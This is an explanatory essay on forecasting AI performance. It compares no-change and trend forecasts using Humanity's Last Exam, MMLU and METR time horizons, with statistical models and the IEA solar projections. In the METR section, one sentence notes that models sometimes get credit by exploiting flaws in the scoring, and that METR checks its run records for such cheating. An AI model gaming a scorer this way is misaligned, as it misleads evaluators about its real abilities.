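# Forecasting AI performance: extending trends, expecting no change, and changing benchmarks

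## What is forecast, and two ways to get it wrong

Forecasting AI performance means estimating how well artificial intelligence systems will do at a given task by a given date. Most forecasts now concern large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from enormous amounts of text. Their developers replace them with stronger versions several times a year. Forecasters use past test scores to predict scores that no system has yet reached. They can go wrong by assuming that systems will stay about as good as they are now or, in the opposite direction, by extending the past trend further than the evidence supports.

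Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 very hard academic questions, has a record on which both mistakes are easy to see. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, released the exam in January 2025. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, reported a best early score of 13.4%, which OpenAI's model o3-mini reached on the questions that need no picture. In late August 2026 Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, led Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* with 55.5%, again on text-only questions. (Artificial Analysis is a firm that tests models independently of the companies that make them.)

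A forecast of no change made in early 2025 would have been wrong by 42 points. Extending the trend also fails, because the best score grew by a factor of about 4.1 in nineteen months, and the same growth over another nineteen months would bring it to 230% on an exam with a maximum of 100%. The factor is rough, since the two scores come from different testers and Artificial Analysis uses a revised set of questions, but no plausible correction would make either forecast right.

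### What a benchmark score measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. For Humanity's Last Exam, Artificial Analysis gives each model one attempt at each question, has a second model compare the answer with the reference answer, and reports the share that match. The score is a percentage with a floor and a ceiling, which are not always 0 and 100.

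A benchmark's floor can be well above 0%, and its practical ceiling well below 100%. One example is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), an older benchmark of multiple-choice questions on subjects from astronomy to international law. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, puts its floor at 25%, the score expected from random guessing. He puts its practical ceiling at about 93%, because around 6.5% of the questions contain errors, and even an honest system that knew everything would lose marks on them.

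The floor of Humanity's Last Exam is odder, because the organisers built it in. They tried each proposed question on several leading models and rejected it if the models could answer it. More than 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 questions that the models could not answer, and human reviewers then cut these to the final 2,500. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that scores at launch were low partly because of this filtering, and warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress. A model could score almost 5% by guessing, since 24% of the questions are multiple-choice with five or more options. So the threefold ratio between the 2.7% scored by OpenAI's GPT-4o and the 8.0% scored by its later model o1 meant very little. A slightly laxer filter would have raised both scores and shrunk the ratio. This is one reason to distrust the factor of 4.1 above, since its denominator depends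 partly on how the organisers chose the questions.

Forecasts usually concern the frontier score, the best score that any system has reached on a benchmark by a given date. The leader can be far ahead of other top systems. In Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025), a table dated 1 April 2025, the leader had 18.6% and the fourth-place model had 8.6%. The frontier score cannot fall while the test and its rules stay the same, but published figures sometimes seem to show a fall. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) gave the best score on 12 February 2026 as 48.4%, by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, whereas Lee, writing in April, named Gemini 3.1 as the leader with 44.7%. The two accounts evidently drew on different lists. Scores also depend on the harness, the software around a model during a test, which determines its tools, memory handling and number of attempts. If a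 forecast does not name the list and test conditions that will be used to judge it, people may later disagree about whether it was right.

A benchmark is saturated when the top systems score so near the ceiling that it can no longer distinguish them. According to Lee, every frontier model since 2024 has scored between 88% and 93% on MMLU, a range so narrow that the differences could be noise. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the American policy research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. (Language models did most of the drafting, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it.) Researchers then write a harder test or revise the old one. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* already lists the original Humanity's Last Exam as a legacy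 evaluation, with HLE-Diamond, a 1,000-question version, in its place.

A forecaster can use training compute as well as scores. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), that a developer uses to train a model. It is easier to predict than a score because someone has to order the chips and pay for the electricity beforehand. Sarma and colleagues count computing trends among the few inputs with real predictive value, since these trends follow from the economics of hardware. The forecaster then needs a way to estimate performance from compute. The usual candidate is a scaling law, a fitted formula that links a model's error to its size, data or training compute.

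### Two meanings of "the status quo"

People often say that a forecast should start from the status quo, but this can mean two things, which lead to different forecasts when the quantity has been changing. It can mean that the level will persist, so if the best score is 55.5% today, the forecast for next year is also 55.5%. It can also mean that the rate of change will persist, so if the best score has been rising by about two points a month, the forecast is that it will keep rising at that rate.

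Let S₁ be the latest score and S₀ the score one period earlier. The no-change forecast for the next period is S₁. The trend forecast is S₁ + (S₁ − S₀) if the forecaster assumes the score will change by the same number of points again, or S₁ × (S₁ / S₀) if the forecaster assumes it will change by the same factor. A forecaster who extends the trend therefore also has to decide which kind of change will continue, and that choice can matter more than anything else in the forecast.

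Neither rule is a mistake in itself. Forecasters who expect no change go wrong when they assume the level will persist even though past results, and what is known about their causes, point to change. Those who extend a trend go wrong when they assume the rate will persist beyond the range the evidence covers, or on a scale that cannot accommodate it.

We can test the rules on the early record of Humanity's Last Exam, since the outcome is known. A forecaster on 1 April 2025 would have had two scores, 13.4% from about two months earlier and 18.6% from Scale AI's table, from which to predict the frontier score in late August 2026.

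| What the forecaster holds constant | Forecast for late August 2026 | Compared with the actual 55.5% |
|---|---|---|
| The score (18.6%) | 18.6% | 37 points too low |
| The gain in points (about 2.6 a month) | 62% | 6 or 7 points too high |
| The growth factor (about 1.39 every two months) | nearly 290% | impossible |

The straight-line forecast looks impressive here partly because of luck. Scale AI gave its leading score a margin of 1.57 points either way, and repeating the calculation with the two ends of that margin gives forecasts of 47% and 77%. The range is wide because the slope is based on two scores only two months apart, and a small error in the slope adds to the forecast's error with every month the line is extended. Still, even the 47% forecast is much closer to the actual result than the no-change forecast.

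Phan and colleagues were bolder than the straight line. They thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025, which required more than three points a month. On Live Science's account the best score was still 48.4% in the middle of the following February, so they were early, though by a modest amount. ("Plausible" is not a probability, and it is hard to say how wrong such a forecast can be.)

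This doesn't mean that one should always extend the straight line. At the average pace since launch, about 2.2 points a month, a line continued from August 2026 reaches 100% in the spring of 2028. Human experts score around 90% in their own fields, and a perfect score would also require every reference answer to be right. The line must bend before it reaches 100%, but its slope so far doesn't show where. Forecasters commonly deal with this by working on a transformed scale that puts the ceiling infinitely far away.

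By 2023, MMLU scores were already near the ceiling. The best score had risen from 43.9% in 2020 to 86.4% in 2023, or about 14 points a year. Two more years at that pace would have given 115%. Lee gives a best score of 90.2% for 2025, by OpenAI's GPT-4.1, so a forecaster who repeated the 2023 score would have been less than four points too low. A forecaster who extended the trend but capped it at 93% to allow for the faulty questions would have been about three points too high. The no-change forecast was nearly right about the score, but not about progress in general. Rising scores on harder tests showed that models kept improving in ways MMLU could no longer measure.

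A trend forecast can be too high or too low, but a no-change forecast can only be exactly right or too low, because a frontier score on an unchanged test cannot fall. A no-change forecast is therefore a lower bound, which a careless reader can mistake for a best guess.

Growth by a constant factor is a sensible forecast for some quantities other than percentages. METR, a research group in Berkeley, California, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Lee puts GPT-2, a 2019 model, at about two seconds and GPT-5, from August 2025, at about three hours, some 5,400 times as long. He calculates that if the time horizon keeps doubling every six or seven months, then in 2027 models will complete tasks that take people a working week, and in 2028 tasks that take a working month.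 That may turn out false, but it isn't absurd like a forecast of 230%, because hours have no upper limit. However, the hardest tasks in the version of METR's test that Lee describes take people about 30 hours, so METR could not use it to confirm a month-long horizon even if a model had one.

### What each error costs

Governments and companies act on forecasts of AI performance, or on unstated assumptions about it, so a miss of 40 points can do harm. Sarma and colleagues sort these decisions by the evidence that should guide them. They argue that safety and security measures should depend on what systems can do and whether that changes existing risks, for instance by shifting the balance between attackers and defenders in computer security. Workforce policy can respond to effects already seen in the labour market. Investment in innovation should continue regardless of when one expects AI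 advances to arrive.

This sorting depends on lead time, because a wrong forecast does the most damage when preparation takes longer than the warning. A retraining scheme can begin after the first job losses appear, though the delay hurts the people who lost their jobs first. A safeguard against a model that helps its users break into computer networks has to exist before anyone releases the model. If the safeguard takes two years to build, someone has to forecast the model two years ahead.

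The no-change error therefore affects safety and regulation most. If a regulator had written rules in early 2025 for systems that failed seven in eight of the exam's questions, those rules would have applied nineteen months later to systems that answered more than half correctly. A regulator can make this error without an explicit forecast, just by writing rules for the systems available at the time.

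Extending a trend too far leads to waste instead. A company that expects too much progress builds data centres for customers who arrive years late or not at all. A legislature that makes the same mistake burdens harmless products with rules against dangers that have not appeared, and fewer people will listen to its next warning. Regulators can make either error, which is partly why people argue so much about regulation.

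How likely an outcome is does not depend on how bad it would be, so even if being caught unprepared is worse than preparing too early, that is no reason to forecast fast progress. A forecast tilted for safety's sake is useless to a reader who wants to weigh the harms differently. Sarma and colleagues keep the two judgements separate, noting that an official and a venture capitalist may accept the same forecast and still reasonably choose different courses. They advise governments to plan for scenarios that are plausible, consequential and demanding, much as defence planners prepare for attacks they think unlikely, and to resist anchoring their plans on "comfortable, seemingly probable futures". They also say that preparations for hard cases tend to help in easier ones. This appeal to experience is reasonable, but no government can prepare for every demanding scenario, and it needs probabilities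 to choose among them.

Planners can rely less on forecasts if they decide in advance which observations would make them change their plans. The RAND report proposes two: AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, or automating more than half of AI research. This only works if someone checks often enough. Sarma and colleagues think yearly assessments are too slow if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s, and the exam's scores support this. A planner who checked the best score in early 2025 and not again until February 2026 would have found that it had risen from 13.4% to 48.4%.

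## When to expect no change

The no-change forecast did badly on Humanity's Last Exam, but in many fields it is hard to beat. The case for it has three premises. Most questions about dramatic events end up being answered "no". The frequency of a kind of event is a better guide than a vivid account of why it will happen this time. Simple rules often predict better than elaborate models. All three are sound, but when a quantity has been rising or falling for years, they support a trend forecast at least as well as a no-change forecast.

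### Dramatic questions and base rates

Forecasting questions tend to come from the news, which favours events that seem about to happen. In *Raising the forecasting waterline (part 1)*, a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest that the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped to run, passes on the advice that a forecaster could beat most of the others by favouring the status quo. Many of the project's questions concerned possibilities that were prominent in the media, and people overrate what comes easily to mind. For example, one question was whether Marine Le Pen would drop out of the French presidential race, and she did not.

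When a quantity changes steadily, the undramatic answer to a question about it can be "yes". *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) reports that the price of solar modules has fallen by about 10% a year on average since 1980. If someone asks whether modules will be cheaper in ten years, answering "no" would predict a break with the past. Answering "no" still works for a dramatic question about the same prices, such as whether they will halve by next year, and a trend forecaster would give the same answer.

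The premise about frequencies needs similar care. Econlib's *Outside First* (2015) quotes Tetlock's example of estimating whether a family owns a pet. A good forecaster starts with the base rate, the share of American households with a pet (about 62%), and only then considers what is known about the family. *Golden rule of forecasting* (Armstrong, Green and Graefe, 2015) draws on Tetlock's study of 27,000 political and economic forecasts by 284 experts to report that experts who rely on unaided judgement tend to give too much weight to recent and vivid events.

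But a base rate depends on which class the forecaster chooses. The price of coal has moved up and down by a factor of about three over 150 years and, after inflation, is now roughly what it was in 1890. The price of solar modules fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. A forecaster who grouped solar modules with energy sources whose prices fluctuate without a lasting trend would have badly underestimated that fall.

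### Simple rules and damped trends

Tetlock's study is also the best-known evidence for simple rules. The average expert did about as well as random guessing, and a second group did somewhat better. According to the passage quoted in Life Itself's *Notes on Tetlock and Gardner's Superforecasting*, even the second group only just beat rules such as "always predict no change" and "predict the recent rate of change". The latter rule extends a trend, so the result supports simple rules but doesn't show that predicting no change is better than extending the trend.

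For technology costs, extending the trend is the simple rule that is hard to beat. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares a trend over time with Wright's law, which relates a product's cost to the total quantity ever produced and so also needs production data. Wright's law performed only slightly better.

A forecaster can also take a position between no change and the full trend. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, developed a method that damps the trend, so that each further step adds less than the one before. If the current level is L and the current slope is T, the forecast h steps ahead is

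L + (φ + φ² + … + φʰ) × T

where φ is a number between 0 and 1 that the method fits to past data. At φ = 0 this is the no-change forecast, and at φ = 1 it is a straight line. With a level of 50, a slope of 2 and φ = 0.8, the forecast rises to 51.6 after one step and never passes 58.

Gardner and McKenzie tried the method on 1,001 series of business, economic and population data. One step ahead, damping reduced the average error only slightly, from 8.7% for a straight line to 8.3%. Eighteen steps ahead, it reduced the error from 24.8% to 21.7%, because straight lines tended to overshoot. Most of the gain came from quarterly and monthly series with erratic trends. In a sample of 111 series, the method damped more than 70% of the quarterly and monthly ones but only about 20% of the yearly ones, most of which had a strong trend. A rival system that damped every series produced forecasts well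 below the data when the trend was strong, and Gardner and McKenzie judged it "overly conservative".

Armstrong and colleagues began with the idea that a forecaster who is uncertain should predict less change. They gave it up because the evidence sometimes supports a large change, and they now call a forecast conservative if it agrees with everything known about the situation and about forecasting methods. Under that definition, damping the trend is usually right, and it cut errors by 12% on average across eight papers. They also advise damping when the forecast covers a longer period than the historical data. Where known causes push against the past trend, they advise dropping the trend, which cut errors by 40% in six-year forecasts of twenty yearly series. But they say that forecasting a slowdown in Moore's law, the doubling of computer performance roughly every two years, "would not be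 conservative" without strong evidence that its causes had changed.

The definition has a drawback, since people disagree about what is known. Armstrong and colleagues themselves call the United Nations climate panel's warming forecasts invalid, though most climate scientists would say the forecasts rest on a well-understood and persistent cause. Goodwin (2015), in *Is a more liberal approach to conservatism needed in forecasting?*, warns that the word "conservative" may mislead. Fildes and Petropoulos (2015), in *Is there a Golden Rule?*, object to applying any such rule without looking at the data.

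### A random walk with drift

A simple model shows what to look for in the data. In a random walk with drift, a series y changes at each step by a fixed amount m, the drift, plus a random shock e:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + m + eₜ

The shocks average zero, have standard deviation s (the noise) and are independent of one another. Their effects are permanent, so a positive shock raises all later values of y. For prices and other quantities that change by a roughly constant factor, y is the logarithm of the quantity, and a drift of −0.10 means a fall of about 10% per step.

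Over the next h steps the series will move by mh plus the sum of h new shocks. A no-change forecast misses all of that movement. The variances of independent shocks add up, so the sum contributes s²h, and the expected squared error is

no change: m²h² + s²h

A trend forecaster has to estimate the drift, and the natural estimate is the average change over the last n steps. It equals the true drift plus the average of n past shocks, so its expected squared error is s²/n. Projecting the estimate h steps ahead multiplies the mistake by h and its square by h². The new shocks again add s²h:

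trend: s²h²/n + s²h

The new shocks add the same error to both forecasts, so extending the trend is more accurate on average when m² is greater than s²/n, that is, when the true drift is larger than the typical error in measuring it. This condition doesn't depend on the horizon h. If the trend is the better forecast for next year, it is also the better forecast for twenty years ahead, as long as the drift stays the same.

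Farmer and Lafond estimated the yearly drift and noise of many technologies from the logarithms of their costs. The table shows the results of the formulas for four of these technologies, for a forecast ten years ahead based on the last five yearly changes.

| | Drift (m) | Noise (s) | Squared error, no change | Squared error, trend | Yearly changes needed for the trend to win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
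| Transistors | −0.50 | 0.24 | 25.6 | 1.7 | 1 |
| Solar modules | −0.10 | 0.15 | 1.23 | 0.68 | 3 |
| Aluminium | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.19 | about 17 |
| Crude oil | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.15 | about 50 |

For solar modules, the no-change forecast typically misses by a factor of 3 and the trend by a factor of 2.3. With 33 yearly changes to learn from instead of five, the trend's typical miss falls to a factor of 1.7. Aluminium is the more instructive case. Its price really does fall in this example, by about 2% a year, and a forecaster with only five years of data still does better to ignore the fall. (The last column is rough for aluminium and oil, because rounding matters a good deal when the drift is so small.)

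In practice nobody knows the true drift, m, and the square of the measured drift exceeds m² by s²/n on average, which tends to make extending the trend look better than it is. A sensible forecaster therefore extends the trend only if the square of the measured drift is more than twice s²/n.

A forecaster can also extend only part of the slope. The fraction that minimises the expected error is m² / (m² + s²/n), which with five years of data is 69% for solar modules and 24% for aluminium. This fraction is the same at every horizon, whereas Gardner and McKenzie's method reduces the slope more at longer horizons, which makes sense only if the drift itself may change.

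### The model's record on past technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the trend forecast by hindcasting, which means forecasting from only the data available in a past year and comparing the forecast with what happened. They made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy sources and household goods. Each forecast used only the five most recent yearly changes, and the horizons ran up to twenty years.

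The squared errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large as they would be if shocks were independent. Farmer and Lafond attribute the excess to shocks that carry over from one year to the next, so that a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. The model matched the errors once they let 63% of each year's shock carry over. With that much carry-over, a run of good years can be mistaken for drift, so a forecaster choosing between the two forecasts needs nearly twice as many years of data before trusting a slope. For solar modules, the requirement rises from three years to about five.

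Forecasts improved as Farmer and Lafond lengthened the record of past data they used from four years to sixteen, which suggests that most of the drifts were fairly stable. At long horizons, progress was slightly slower than the trend implied. The difference could have been chance for forecasts up to eleven years ahead, and there is little data beyond that.

These results make extending the trend look more reliable than it is, because Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their 66 technologies for showing no statistically significant improvement over their whole record. The 13 included crude oil, American corn and nuclear electricity, whose cost went up. A forecaster at the start of those records could not have known which ones to drop. The test is good evidence that technologies that have been improving tend to keep improving, but it doesn't show how likely a new technology is to improve.

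### Two biases that resemble caution

Someone who predicts no change may have weighed drift against noise, or may just be comfortable with things as they are. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, found that people stick with an existing option more often than they should, both in experiments and in university teachers' real choices of health and retirement plans. These findings are about decisions and don't show that people also forecast too little change. A teacher may keep an old health plan without believing that it will still be the best one next year.

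A second bias, for which there is more direct evidence, is the tendency to underestimate exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor at each step. In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a series of this kind and asked them to continue it to its tenth year. Nine in ten gave less than half the correct value. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* reports that people do apply a constant growth factor, but typically with less than a fifth of the true exponent. Such a person would continue a series that doubles every year as if it grew by less than 15% a year. Showing people a longer series did not help.

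The difficulty seems specific to growth that compounds. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) had 521 people extend trends in scatterplots. The participants were precise and largely unbiased when the trend was a straight line. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found that presentation also matters, with much smaller errors when the series went down instead of up. People might therefore judge the falling price of solar modules better than the rising number of modules.

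These biases don't show that a particular no-change forecast is wrong, since someone biased toward expecting no change will still be right about the price of coal. Expecting no change is a reasoned default rather than a bias if the forecaster would abandon it when the drift was large compared with the noise.

### Solar power and the International Energy Agency

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, has faced this criticism for years. The Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra drew a widely copied graph comparing the solar installations in successive editions of its annual *World Energy Outlook*, which sets out scenarios for the coming decades, with those that followed. According to Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the central scenario in each edition kept yearly installations roughly flat at their current level, though that level had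 risen since the previous edition. In the 2018 edition, yearly installations declined until 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018).

If the world installs the same number of solar panels every year, total capacity still grows in a straight line. The IEA expected yearly additions, which were growing fast, to stay the same, so its scenario was a no-change forecast for additions but not for total capacity.

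The agency denies that these were forecasts. It has written in its Outlook that "none of the scenarios should be viewed as a forecast" (Carbon Brief, *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals*). When a journalist raised the low solar figures in 2015, the agency's head, Fatih Birol, replied that its projections are based on the government support in place at the time. He added that 95% of its renewable projections, those for hydropower and wind, had been "on the dot" (both replies are in pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics*).

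This defence is fair for a single edition, because a projection that assumes today's policies has not failed if governments then adopt stronger ones. It is weaker for the whole series, because governments keep changing policy in this field, and holding it fixed for twenty years amounts to assuming no change. Random errors would also fall in both directions, but a study of every Outlook from 1993 to 2022, described by pv magazine, found that the solar power projections were largely too low, while those for energy demand were largely accurate. Critics made the same complaint about the IEA's medium-term report on renewables, which the agency calls a forecast. According to RenewEconomy, the Energy Watch Group, a long-standing opponent of the agency's figures, argued that one edition implied solar installations would peak in 2016.

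Solar power is also an example of the opposite error, extending a trend too far. In 2015 Farmer and Lafond noted that if solar energy kept growing at its past rate, it could meet 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027. An optimistic IEA scenario had solar panels generating 16% of electricity, which is only part of energy consumption, in 2050. 2027 is almost here, and solar power is still far short of 20% of the world's energy. Farmer and Lafond gave no error estimate for their figure and warned that production strays from steady exponential growth more than cost does.

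## Extending a performance curve

To extend a trend, a forecaster has to choose what to measure, on what scale, over which years and for which models. Different choices produce different curves. With METR's time horizons, changing only the range of years changes a one-year forecast from 19 hours to 93 hours.

The quantity a forecaster chooses limits how far back the curve can go. A single benchmark distinguishes between models only while they score in the middle of its range, and according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, models now pass through the middle too fast for any one benchmark to show a long-run trend. Forecasters can avoid this problem by combining many benchmarks into one index, as Epoch AI does, or by using a quantity with no upper limit, such as the time horizon. But anyone forecasting the score on a particular test has to work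 in percentages.

### Percentages and the logit scale

A straight line through percentages eventually passes 100%. The usual remedy is to draw the line on the logit scale, which replaces a score p, written as a fraction, with

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The ratio inside the brackets is the odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. At 50% the odds are 1 and the logit is 0. The logit rises without limit as the score approaches 100% and falls without limit as the score approaches 0%. A rising straight line on this scale therefore becomes an S-shaped curve in percentages, which flattens as it nears 100%.

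Suppose the best score on a test has risen from 13.4%, the launch figure for Humanity's Last Exam, to 61.4%. Repeating the rise in percentage points would give 109.4%, which is impossible. On the logit scale, the score rose by 2.33, from −1.87 to 0.46. Repeating that rise gives 2.79, or about 94%. Equivalently, the odds grew by a factor of about 10, from 0.155 to 1.59, and the forecaster assumes they will grow by that factor again, to about 16.

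If the end point is 55.5%, the exam's best score in late August 2026, the method gives 91% for March 2028, while a straight line in points gives 98%. A six-point difference in the latest score becomes a three-point difference in the forecast. Forecasts near 100% therefore look more precise than they are, because a model that scores 94% makes a third fewer mistakes than one that scores 91%.

On a log-odds scale, a rise from 1% to 2% counts for as much as a rise from 50% to 67%, so a few lucky guesses by an early model can change the slope of the whole line. This makes the low early scores on Humanity's Last Exam, which partly reflect how the organisers filtered the questions, risky starting points for a trend.

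The formula also assumes a floor of 0% and a ceiling of 100%. For a test with floor f and ceiling c, the forecaster can use ln((S − f) / (c − S)) instead, where S is the score. For MMLU, the older multiple-choice test, extending the rise between 2020 and 2023 on the ordinary logit scale gives a forecast of 96% for 2025, which is higher than the test's faulty questions allow. With a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 93%, the forecast is 92%, about two points above the actual best score. This method requires a good estimate of the ceiling, which is hard to get before someone has checked the test's answers.

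Using the logit scale prevents impossible forecasts, but it is no reason to expect progress to follow a straight line on that scale. A straight line fits any two scores perfectly on any scale, so that fit is not evidence of a linear trend.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the time horizon to compare models with widely different abilities. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that no existing benchmark had questions both easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for the models of 2025, so Kwa and colleagues combined three sets of tasks. One consists of 66 single steps of software work that each take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. Another, RE-Bench, consists of machine-learning research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.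 HCAST, a larger collection, supplies most of the rest. Time Horizon 1.1, the version METR has used since January 2026, has 228 tasks.

METR puts these tasks on a common scale by timing people. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person one hour and another person four counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable human time, it uses an expert's estimate or times from its own quality checks.

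METR then gives the model the same tasks, with software that lets it use tools, and runs each task six times. A program scores each run. Models sometimes get credit without doing the task, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, so METR searches the records of the runs for signs of cheating, and human reviewers check the suspicious ones.

For each model METR now has a success rate on tasks of many different lengths, and it fits a logistic curve to them. If t is the length of a task, the curve can be written

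logit(p) = b × log₂(H / t)

where p is the probability of success and b is a positive number. On a task of length H the logarithm is zero and p is 50%, so H is the 50% time horizon. Every doubling of the task's length lowers the logit by b, which means that it divides the odds of success by the same factor.

METR's January 2026 table gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes. With b set at 0.7 for illustration, a model with this horizon would succeed on 84% of one-hour tasks and 21% of twenty-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, where the curve crosses 80%, would be 81 minutes. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out how large the gap between the two horizons is in METR's results. The shorter horizon is more relevant to a reader who needs dependable work.

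A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, so a model with a five-hour horizon may finish a five-hour task in far less time than a person. The model may also succeed reliably on some tasks of that length and fail reliably on others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon it had estimated at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

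The method assumes that the time a task takes people is a fair guide to how hard it is for models. *The latest AI scaling graph* praises the care that went into the tasks but calls this premise flawed. One example is a program for matching payments across time zones and currencies, which METR's data list at 23 hours and 37 minutes. A model might find it easier or harder than another task that takes people equally long, for reasons unrelated to human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's public data, partly answers this criticism. It finds that the logarithm of human time predicts difficulty for AI well overall, though the relation has a marked kink between 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, a doubling of the horizon may not represent the same gain in ability as it does elsewhere.

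### From horizons to a doubling time

The last step is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against the date on which each model came out:

log₂(H) = a + d / D

Here d is the release date in days, a is a constant, and D is the doubling time of H. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months between 2019 and early 2025.

METR also tried fitting a straight line to the horizons themselves and a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a definite date. Both fitted the data much worse. METR rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no sign of growth slowing down. The early part of an S-curve looks exponential, and with only that part, small changes in the data can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. This is a sound reason not to estimate a ceiling from the curve, but it isn't evidence that no ceiling exists.

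Errors in human timing do not necessarily change the doubling time. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people. If those people were all 30% slower than typical experts, every horizon would be 30% too long, but the doubling time would be the same. The doubling time would change if the percentage error varied with the length of the task. That is a real possibility, because METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the other 26. If people overestimate long tasks by a larger percentage than short ones, the horizons of recent models will appear to grow faster than they do.

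A forecaster also has to decide which models to include when fitting the line. A line through all models would mix the leaders with small, cheap models that weren't built to break records, and its slope would depend on how many of each METR happened to test. METR's trend follows models that were at the frontier when they came out, 11 of the 14 it re-estimated in January 2026. This suits a forecast of the frontier score, but it tends to put the frontier slightly too high, because when several models are about equally good, the one with the luckiest result sets the record. This bias grows as measurements become noisier, which can make the line too steep. The effect is probably modest, since competing models face the same tasks and an odd selection of tasks will help or hurt them together.

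METR also doesn't test every leading system. In May 2026, it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a time horizon. If a model METR didn't measure would have set a record, it won't appear on the curve, and the next record METR measures will look like a bigger jump.

### The choice of window

METR reports three doubling times in its January 2026 table, each for a different period of past data. The table below extends each trend from the 320-minute horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025. The number of doublings needed to reach a given horizon is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of that horizon to the starting value. Reaching a 40-hour week takes 2.9 doublings, and reaching a working year of 2,000 hours takes 8.6.

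| Window | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon after twelve months | Reaches 40 hours | Reaches 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours | June 2027 | mid-2030 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 37 hours | December 2026 | December 2028 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 93 hours | August 2026 | December 2027 |

The starting value affects the forecast less than the window does. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, according to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. Lowering the starting value by the full 20% would reduce the highest forecast from 93 hours to 74.

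Sampling error is larger. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. Extending it for a year with a doubling time of 131 days gives a range of 20 to 84 hours. Varying only the doubling time, across its own interval of 107 to 161 days, gives a range of 26 to 57 hours.

A long window averages out more noise, but it can include years in which progress had a different pace. A short window is more up to date but less reliable because, as in the random walk with drift, the error in a measured slope shrinks as the record gets longer. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated that the doubling time was about 135 days in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. Five months later, METR's estimate for 2024 and 2025 together was 109 days on its old tasks and 89 days on its new ones, both shorter than Greenblatt's figure for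 either year. A few new models and a revised set of tasks had changed the estimate by more than a month.

Small differences in a short doubling time also have large effects on annual growth. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January update, describes the recent pace as a doubling every three and a half months, or growth of about 10 times a year. METR's figure of 89 days is only about two and a half weeks shorter, but it implies growth of 17 times a year.

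A forecaster can make the choice of window less arbitrary by testing for a break in the trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, but none on a fourth, WeirdML V2, on which models work without outside tools. Epoch AI could easily have missed a break in WeirdML because it had only about a year of results from before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These results support a shorter window for software tasks like METR's, but much less so for work that a program can't easily check, which developers have focused on less.

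Forecasters can consider several windows instead of picking one. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, forecast the best 50% horizon at the end of the year. Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and that she raised her median to 24 because recent progress might be faster. She gave a 60% chance to a range of 15 to 40 hours, which is narrower than the table's range of 19 to 93, although her forecast also had to allow for sampling error.

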